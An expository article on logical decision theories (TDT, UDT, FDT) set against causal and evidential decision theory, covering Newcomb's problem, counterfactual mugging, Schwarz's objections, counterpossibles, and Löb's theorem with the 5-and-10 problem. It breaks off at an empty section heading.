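# Logical counterfactuals in decision theory and the problem of other agents running the same algorithm

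## Choices, predictors and agents as programs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of her options depend on things she does not know or control. The standard theories treat a choice as a physical act, such as taking a box or pressing a button, and evaluate it by what follows from that act. Logical decision theory is a family of more recent proposals that treat a choice as the output of a computation, and evaluate it by what would follow if that computation returned different outputs. Its main members are timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). The change matters whenever the same computation, or a good model of it, runs in more than one place, as when someone has predicted the agent's choice. It matters in a less obvious way when the other party is also an agent, reasoning the same way about the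 first.

### Expected utility and two standard problems

All of these theories start from expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much she wants it, and a probability for each option she might take. She multiplies probability by utility, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule as

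EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent does a, then o results". Rival decision theories can share this formula. They differ over what the arrow means.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box. Nothing she does now can change what box B contains.

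The Prisoner's Dilemma replaces the predictor with a second player. The two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff in utility.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

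### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, so her act counts as evidence about the rest of the world. If she takes one box, the probability that box B is full is 99%, which gives an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both boxes gives 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. She therefore takes one box, and with these prizes she would do so against any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, her choice depends on the probability r that the other player's move matches hers, which is assumed to be the same whichever move she makes. Cooperating has an expected utility of 3r and defecting has r + 5(1 − r), so she cooperates if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

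Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. The probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that this dependence must be causal rather than merely evidential. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) expresses this with Judea Pearl's "do" notation. The agent draws a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, sets her own act to the value under consideration, and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are not downstream of her act. If she thinks the box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever p is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is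 worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, so she defects. On the usual reading of CDT, she defects even against an exact copy of herself.

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the main considerations. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while most of those who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see inside box B would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, so the agent can follow that advice without hearing it. They reply to the one-boxers that those who took one box got more money because they had better options. The one-boxers were in effect choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the two-boxers were choosing between nothing and $1,000.

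EDT has an awkward case of its own, the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that the two go together only because a lesion produces both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth 1,000,000. On the standard analysis a follower of EDT gives up smoking, since to smoke would be bad news about her arteries, although abstaining does nothing for her health. A follower of CDT smokes. (Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows her own desires well enough will smoke too, because her act then tells her nothing new about the lesion.)

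The search for a third theory comes largely from people who want to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither older theory captures the difference between these problems, which is that the predictor works from a model of how the agent reasons and the lesion does not. EDT is still disputed. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) argues that EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem does not show this, because other theories, including FDT, give the same verdict on it.

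### Nash equilibrium and backward induction

Game theory deals with several choosers at once, and one of its common tools is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing her own strategy while the others kept theirs. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. If both players are cooperating, either can raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, but a player who switches alone when both are defecting drops from 1 to 0. Other games have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left and also if both keep right, and they cannot tell from the definition which to expect.

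Backward induction applies to games in which players take turns. The method is to work out what the last player to move would do in each position she might face, then what the player before her would do given that, and so on back to the start. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) uses an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which a player named Row moves first and a player named Column sees the move and replies.

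| Row's payoff, Column's payoff | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays No-D** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by playing U whatever Row does, getting 4 instead of 3 after No-D and 2 instead of 1 after D. Row foresees this and plays D, which yields 2 rather than the 1 from No-D. Both end with 2, although No-D followed by No-U would have given Row 4 and Column 3. Both would do better if Column could bind herself in advance to answer No-D with No-U, but backward induction rules out such a promise because she has no reason to keep it once Row has moved. The case for two-boxing has the same structure, in that at each step a player treats whatever has already happened as fixed and chooses the best continuation.

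### The agent as a program

The computational view of choice is easiest to state for an agent that is a computer program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S. The algorithm receives an input string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. Dai then asks what the consequences are of S returning Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

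If the program is deterministic, the same code on the same input always gives the same output. What S returns on X is therefore a mathematical fact, like the product of 123 and 456, and it holds whether or not any machine has yet run the code. In general, the program has no quicker way to learn this fact than by running S on X. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world selects exactly one action. They add that evaluating the alternatives requires describing a world in which the procedure does something it does not in fact do, and conclude that there is not yet a satisfactory theory of such descriptions.

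An agent in this position is uncertain about her own output because she has not computed it, even though it follows from what she already knows. This uncertainty is logical. For example, the definition of pi determines its billionth decimal digit, and anyone with a standard algorithm and enough time can find it. Someone who has not done the calculation may still reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of about one tenth, and bet accordingly. Uncertainty about a coin toss is different because it comes from a lack of information about the world. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, because its axioms give every logical truth probability 1, so a reasoner who fully obeyed them would already be certain of the digit. Dai assumes that the algorithm has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the missing probabilities, and describes the handling of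 logical uncertainty as an open problem.

Logical uncertainty can also link things that have no causal contact. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the exact initial state of both machines. On a standard causal graph nothing further connects them, so her remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of her uncertainty about the other. But if she learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude at once that the one on Venus does too, before light could have passed between them. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the result of the multiplication, with both displays depending on it. An agent and a predictor who has studied her code are related in much the same way, and logical decision theorists treat them accordingly.

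### From superrationality to functional decision theory

The idea that similar reasoners should expect to reach similar conclusions is older than any of these formalisms. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it "superrationality" in his *Scientific American* columns of the early 1980s. He argued that players who know each other to be equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, and should therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The philosopher David Lewis had already argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike is a form of Newcomb's problem, although he did not consider this a reason to cooperate. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contributed a harder version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

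Dai posted his proposal, later named updateless decision theory, on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been referring there to his own unpublished theory, TDT, and he posted a summary of it within a week. His full paper followed in 2010 from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and presented TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced FDT that March with a first version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a longer exposition. Levinstein and Soares published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020.

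The theory has not won general acceptance. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends the orthodox verdict that taking both boxes is rational in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even though those who take one usually end up richer. He rejects the assumption that a pattern of behaviour is rational because it is good for the agent to have it. Levinstein and Soares, who advocate FDT, concede that a full specification of it needs a theory of logical counterfactuals (claims about what would be the case if a computation with a fixed output had returned a different one) and an account of when two algorithms are similar. They leave both to future work because they think the verdicts in their examples are clear without them.

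### A predictor and another agent

Those examples mostly involve predictors, which are simple to reason about, however hard they would be to build. If S(x) is the agent's output on her input x, the predictor's action is F(S(x)), where F is a rule that the agent knows in advance. Under this rule, the predictor fills box B if the output is "one box" and leaves it empty if the output is "two boxes", with occasional errors. The agent can apply F to each possible output and compare the results. F has no goals and does not change in response to how she uses it.

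In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a second agent replaces the predictor. This agent is a program T with its own input and goals. Each program's move depends on what it concludes about the other. If T is an exact copy of S with the same input, S can still determine what T does when S defects, because T defects too. If T shares only part of S's reasoning, or chooses its move based on how S would respond, the description of the game does not supply a rule like F.

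Yudkowsky made this distinction himself in the comments on his 2009 post. A commenter had described a tournament in which TDT programs learn what kind of program they may be facing and choose accordingly, and in which it is better to enter a program that runs CDT. Yudkowsky replied that the original theory was for dilemmas where the other party's "behavior is just a direct transform of your behavior". It did not cover an opponent whose move depends on how the agent's decision depends on the opponent's own. He listed that case among the open problems, along with the question of who "acts first" when neither side moves before the other in time. It is hard to say what an agent should suppose about another program's output when she supposes that her own had been different, because the other program may be running the same reasoning about hers.

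## How the procedure solves problems with a predictor

An agent facing a predictor can evaluate each possible output by working out what the predictor would have done if she were going to return it. Dai's algorithm, TDT and FDT express this calculation in different ways. They agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about counterfactual mugging, in which the agent already knows that she can gain nothing more by doing what the predictor rewards.

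### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai works out what follows from an algorithm S returning output Y on input X, starting with the effect on other programs. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and someone who knows the program can trace what it does next. Another program may call a different subroutine, S′, that returns the same output as S on every input, the same output on some inputs, or only the first bit of S's output. Because of this logical relation, the output of S has consequences for that program too.

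Dai also treats the physical universe as a program, one that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent who cares about the world therefore cares about how this program runs. She may not know which program describes her universe, so Dai gives S a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. E1 is a complete execution history of P1, E2 of P2, and so on. A utility function U assigns a number to each combination of histories. In the simplest case, what she wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, and this amounts to giving each program a probability and each of its histories a utility.

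When S receives the input X, it does the following:

1. It takes a possible output Y.
2. It inspects the programs P1, P2, … and gives each combination of histories a probability, P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩), on the supposition that S returns Y on input X.
3. It multiplies each of these probabilities by the utility of the combination and adds up the products: Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).
4. It repeats this for every other possible output, and returns the one with the highest total.

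Nearly all the difficulty is in step 2, which Dai assigns to an assumed "mathematical intuition" module. The module must give probabilities for how each program would run under every possible output of S, although S will return only one of them. What it means to suppose that S returns one of the others is a separate problem. If the module gives bad probabilities, the other steps will maximise the wrong quantity. Dai also calls the use of expected utility in step 3 a temporary placeholder, because it assumes that mathematical uncertainty should enter decisions in the same way as ordinary uncertainty. He leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

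The algorithm is still usable where anyone can do the module's work by reading the code, as in Newcomb's problem. The world-program calls a prediction function on S, puts $1,000,000 in box B if the result is "one box", then calls S itself and pays out accordingly. If the prediction matches the output of S 99% of the time, "one box" has an expected payoff of $990,000 and "two boxes" $11,000, so S returns "one box". EDT gives the same values, but it derives them from the correlation between choices and box contents, while Dai's algorithm derives them from where the world-program uses the output of S. In a program for the smoking lesion, the part that determines who gets cancer would not use the output of S, so the chance of cancer would be the same under both outputs and S would return "smoke".

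### A node for the computation

TDT reaches the same answer with a causal graph. It starts from the pair of distant calculators that an observer has inspected completely but whose answer she has not worked out. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky uses bets to show why a graph of only physical causes fails here. Suppose the observer knows that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks the two equally likely. On the ordinary graph, the displays are independent once she knows the state of both machines. She should then assign a 25% probability to the first calculator showing 669,186 and the second showing 669,168, and pay up to $25 for a bet that wins $100 if that happens. No sensible person would pay even ten cents for it. TDT removes the mistake by adding a node for the result of the multiplication.

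The node stands for a complete computation, meaning an algorithm together with its input, since one algorithm can return different outputs on different inputs. An observer learns the node's value only indirectly, from a display or by doing the sum on paper, which is another physical process that depends on the node. Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about a computation behaves, in inference, much like uncertainty about a common cause. He does not claim that abstract computations exist somewhere and act on physical objects.

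The agent then includes a node for her own decision. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, Andy chooses at 8 a.m., after the predictor has simulated him. Andy's choice and the simulation's choice both depend on the node for his decision computation. The timeless procedure calculates the graph's expected utility for each value of that node and returns the value with the highest expected utility. If the simulation is exact, "one box" has an expected utility of 1,000,000 and "two boxes" has 1,000.

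The argument works even without an exact simulation, as long as the predictor's computation returns "one box" whenever Andy's does and "two boxes" whenever his does. If Andy is unsure whether the two computations match, he can add a variable for it. If they match with probability g, and the contents of box B are otherwise independent of his output, taking one box gains him 1,000,000g and costs him 1,000, so he should do it if g is above 0.1%. Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps to it.

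FDT supplies a formula and a name, *subjunctive dependence*, for the relation that the new arrows represent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had shown a different result. Correlation alone is not enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, making the one in Paris green would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The prediction in Newcomb's problem subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function, but the cancer in the smoking lesion problem does not.

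In the formulas for the two theories, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. "Argmax" selects the act a with the highest expected value E.

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

On the right of the second formula, FDT(P, G, x) names a node in the agent's own graph that stands for the output of the function she is now computing. She can include this node without knowing its value, and a 1938 theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. A follower of FDT sets the node for her function's output, while a follower of CDT sets the node for her physical act. The CDT formula also has the term Obs = x, which the FDT formula lacks.

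In Newcomb's problem, setting the function's output to "one box" changes both the act and the prediction, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who knows she follows FDT should not take the extra $1,000, even though she is already 99% sure that box B is full. She cannot use that 99% to evaluate two-boxing, because she has to suppose that her function returned "two boxes", and under that supposition the predictor has probably left box B empty.

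These solutions depend on having the right graph. Pearl has explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable account for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The graph therefore plays the same role in FDT as the mathematical intuition does in Dai's algorithm, and FDT likewise takes it as given.

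FDT and EDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised. In this problem, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. Under EDT, an agent who has received the letter pays, because given the letter, paying means that she has no termites. She would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly. Under FDT she refuses, because her output affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is p and the predictor never errs, being disposed to pay costs her $1,000(1 − p) on average and saves her nothing.

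### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, devised a case in which the agent has to act on a possibility she knows did not happen. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. She knows these rules, the coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

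Dai writes the problem as a short program that takes the result of the toss and starts the agent with a balance of 100. On heads, it subtracts 100 if S returns "give $100" when given "heads". On tails, it adds 10,000 if the function Omega_Predict, given S and "heads", returns "give $100". The results below assume that Omega never errs and that utility equals the final balance.

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
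|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

S therefore returns "give $100". This does not require Omega to predict perfectly. Paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point, because it costs $100 in one case out of two and can bring $10,000 in the other.

An agent who updates on the coin does worse on average than one who pays. Once she sees heads, her probability for heads goes from 0.5 to 1, and she stops counting the run of the program in which she could win $10,000. She compares a balance of $0 if she pays with $100 if she refuses, so she refuses. Omega foresees this and gives her nothing on tails, so her average balance is $100. If she could have bound herself before the toss, she would have chosen to pay.

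Dai's algorithm omits this step. The input "heads" determines which of its outputs S is choosing, but S still averages over both results of the toss. S may ignore a program only if the program never calls it with the present input and does not otherwise depend on its output for that input. The run after tails never calls S with "heads", but Omega_Predict depends on what S would return if it did, so S must take that run into account.

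Evidence is still useful. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. As someone draws them out one by one, S must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The best output is always the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, so 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red ball, which is also what Bayesian updating gives. The two methods agree here because a prediction made after one sequence of draws does not affect the score in any other sequence, unlike in counterfactual mugging, where what the agent does after heads affects the outcome after tails.

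The 2009 version of TDT did not handle this case. A graph with a node for the agent's decision connects her payment on heads with Omega's prediction. But the TDT agent conditions on heads before she evaluates her options, so the prediction affects only the tails branch, which now has probability zero. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was outside the class his theory covered. Dai replied that his own algorithm kept the original probabilities whatever it observed, and he credited Nesov with this solution.

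Yudkowsky came to think that any agent who expects to face such problems might have to accept this, but he called it "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". In his example, a coin is tossed. If it lands tails, one copy of the agent wakes in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy wakes in a red room and an enormous number wake in green rooms. An agent who wakes in a red room and thinks of herself as a random pick from the copies that exist will be almost certain of tails, because on heads she would almost surely have woken in a green room. But an agent who follows Dai's algorithm acts as if the chance of tails were still one half.

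FDT sides with UDT on this point. Its formula has no term for conditioning on the observation. What the agent sees determines which node she sets, in this case the output of her function on the input "heads", and she evaluates it over both results of the toss. (In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she chooses a whole policy at once, which makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents.)

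### Why predictors are easy to handle

In all of these problems, the agent's reasoning only has to settle her own output. Once she supposes an output, every other step of the world-program either follows or has a stated probability. One commenter on Dai's post turned this into a simple recipe. The world-program contains calls to an "oracle", a sealed function that is guaranteed to return whatever the agent's program will return. For each option, the agent's program substitutes that option for every oracle call, runs the world-program and records the payoff. It then returns the option with the highest payoff. Newcomb's problem takes two runs, one for each option. The two programs don't simulate each other in an endless loop, because the agent's program never looks inside the oracle.

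The recipe works because the predictor only applies a fixed rule to the agent's output and has no goals of its own. It responds to a given output in the same way however the agent reached that output. The agent therefore has one case to consider for each output, and each output determines the outcome or at least the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

Dai, who was less impressed by the recipe than its inventor was, pointed out that whoever writes the world-program and marks the oracle calls may already have solved most of the problem. An AI that met Omega in real life would have to discover which parts of the world depend on its output. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide such questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The AI would have to use methods that are sometimes wrong and rely on the mathematical intuition to handle the resulting uncertainty. The standard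 examples have clear answers because the problem descriptions specify the dependence.

### Whether doing better makes an act rational

Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether it shows that one-boxing or paying Omega is rational. The disagreement is sharpest in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor, again 99% accurate, fills box B if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. The table compares an agent who would take only the full box with one who always takes both boxes. Both agents take the $1,000 if box B is empty.

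| | Sees box B full | Sees box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes only B when it is full** | 99% of the time, gets 1,000,000 | 1% of the time, gets 1,000 | 990,010 |
| **Always takes both** | 1% of the time, gets 1,001,000 | 99% of the time, gets 1,000 | 11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the last column to argue that anyone about to learn which decision theory their beloved daughter follows should hope it is FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. They say it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents should hide from their children.

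Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. Of two people facing the same full box, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. He also gives the example of an agent who can make a single payment of $1 to stop a blackmailer from revealing a secret that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. Under FDT she refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane because she is already facing a blackmailer, so avoiding blackmail is not one of her options.

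In 2019 a commenter replied to Schwarz that an infallible blackmailer would never blackmail an agent who was going to refuse, and that a merely reliable one would blackmail her so rarely that she would still come out ahead. Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred a test that compares how the theories do in many kinds of problem and ignores how the agent came to face them. He added that he could not prove his test was better.

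In 2020, a reader passed on to Schwarz another reply from LessWrong, that the agent cannot assume she is real. She may be the hypothetical agent whose response the blackmailer is predicting, in which case refusing would prevent the blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The LessWrong reply has some force if the predictor runs a simulation detailed enough to have experiences. But Yudkowsky and Soares also allow a predictor who works from notes on scratch paper, and an agent could not wonder whether she was a set of notes.

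The argument from precommitment is harder for a causal decision theorist to dismiss, because it relies on her own theory. Before the predictor has examined her, a follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box, since that would cause the predictor to fill it. Yudkowsky observes that she would see no reason to bind herself in cases like the smoking lesion, so even by her own standards those cases differ from Newcomb's problem. The hitchhiker problem, due to Derek Parfit, has the same structure with higher stakes. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will rescue an agent from the desert only if the agent will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who has reached the city keeps the money, so the driver can tell that any promise to pay is a lie and leaves the agent to die. Many people who would take both transparent boxes feel that the hitchhiker should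 pay, although Yudkowsky and Soares show that the two choices are equivalent. They conclude that an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself against her own later rational choices. That position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that an agent who follows the correct theory should want to keep following it.

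Causal decision theorists have long said that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Any theory can look good in a problem built to reward it, such as one where a predictor gives money only to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. They call the alphabet problem unfair because it rewards a way of deciding, and Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to the predicted act. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box, which the agent cannot affect. The definition does favour FDT, but the usual argument for two-boxing likewise favours CDT.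 The argument is that two-boxing is better whatever is in the box, which assumes that the agent should hold the contents fixed while she varies her choice.

Schwarz also doubts that building a successful agent requires FDT. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse blackmail, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with that twin. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like it practically never arise. This is a good answer to the claim that FDT is needed in practice, but it does not address what an agent with fixed, selfish goals should do when she meets a predictor.

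Schwarz's most original example has no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he has them and is miserable. Someone in his position who follows CDT has no children and a better life. A commenter objected that the story cannot have a beginning, because the first ancestor had no such father to consider and would have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he had not meant the father's choice to match the son's with certainty, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The father made his own decision earlier and, unlike Omega, was not responding to the son's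 choice. The son's reasoning depends entirely on the assumption that both of them were computing the same function.

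## What it means to suppose that a program returned something else

Dai's algorithm and FDT both depend on claims about what would happen if a program returned an output that it does not return. These claims are harder to interpret than ordinary counterfactuals. If a woman caught her train this morning, there is a possible world in which she missed it, and we can ask what happened in it. But if a deterministic program S returns "one box" on input X, there is no possible world in which S returns "two boxes" on X, just as there is none in which 123 × 456 equals 56,089. A conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible is called a counterpossible.

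### Why ordinary conditionals do not help

On the standard account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever C is. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish. On the standard account, it is true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave just as they do now. In the same way, if S returns "one box", it is true both that box B would be empty if S returned "two boxes" and that it would be full, so an agent cannot use these conditionals to choose between options.

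Yet people seem able to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the internet's cryptography would fail. That claim would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ.

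Formal logic has a simpler conditional, material implication. "A → B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If an agent takes $5, then "she takes $10 → she gets nothing" is true, and so is "she takes $10 → she gets a million dollars". The corresponding fact about proofs is the principle of explosion, by which any statement follows from a contradiction.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suspects that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows and stop when they reach a contradiction. If FDT agents did the same, they would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, turns this into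 an argument against FDT. If act a leads to a better outcome than act b, FDT outputs a. Then "FDT outputs b" is logically false, and one can derive from it that b leads to something better still, so FDT should have output b. The argument assumes that every logical consequence of the supposition counts, so a defender of FDT has to reject that assumption and say which consequences do count.

The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, so it is undefined if the agent is certain that she will not perform the act. Giving every act a small positive probability avoids dividing by zero, but the result can still mislead. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent who will almost certainly take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had struck her hardware. Conditional on taking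 the best option, she has a damaged processor and would pay a significant sum to have herself reset. That expense makes the best option look worse than it is, because the damage would have led to the choice rather than resulted from it.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Material implication nevertheless gives a workable agent in some cases, and the way it fails is instructive. In *Two Attempts*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that evaluates its options by looking for proofs. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express claims about programs and about its own proofs, because one can encode both as numbers. The agent A and the environment E are programs, and A has a description of each. It proceeds as follows:

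1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome o, it goes through the available actions and asks, for each action a, whether PA proves "A returns a → E returns o".
3. It returns the first action for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is none for any outcome, it returns a default action.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this agent first looks for a proof that one of its moves yields 5. It finds none, because the copy's move will match its own. It then looks for a proof that a move yields 3, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates. No one has to specify which parts of the environment depend on the agent's output, because any proof about what E returns has to trace the effects of A's output through E's code, including through the copy.

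PA can prove facts about A's code, and if it proves that A will not take some action, every implication that assumes A takes that action becomes provable. This problem can arise even though A does not know its own output when it begins and so seems to be comparing hypotheses that could all still be true.

### Löb's theorem and the 5-and-10 problem

The 5-and-10 problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent A chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and the world-program U pays it the value of whichever it takes. This agent uses a slightly different rule from the one above. It asks whether there are two numbers x and y, with x greater than y, for which PA proves

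(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y).

The agent takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10. It ends up taking the $5, even though the rule seems harmless.

The explanation depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every statement P, since this only expresses confidence in its own proofs. Löb's theorem is that PA can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

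If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in PA, to □L → P. If PA proves L, it proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because a proof of L can be checked in PA, and so it proves P. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □L → □P. Now suppose PA also proves □P → P. Then it proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and therefore P, by the first argument.

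To apply this to the two bills, let P be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's test succeeds, with x = 5 and y = 0, so A = 5.
3. The world-program pays 5 when A = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. Since A = 5, the statement "A = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true.
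6. Steps 1 to 5 use nothing except the code of A and U, so PA can prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent's test succeeds and it takes the $5.

PA has not proved anything false here. The implication "A = 10 → U = 0" is true, but only because the agent does not take the $10, and it does not take the $10 because of this implication. Researchers call such a proof spurious. Nothing in it is about what the $10 bill is worth, and the agent would have received $10 if it had taken it. (Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs can have a similar problem. The same theorem can also work in agents' favour, by allowing programs that read each other's code to cooperate.)

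### Two repairs and their costs

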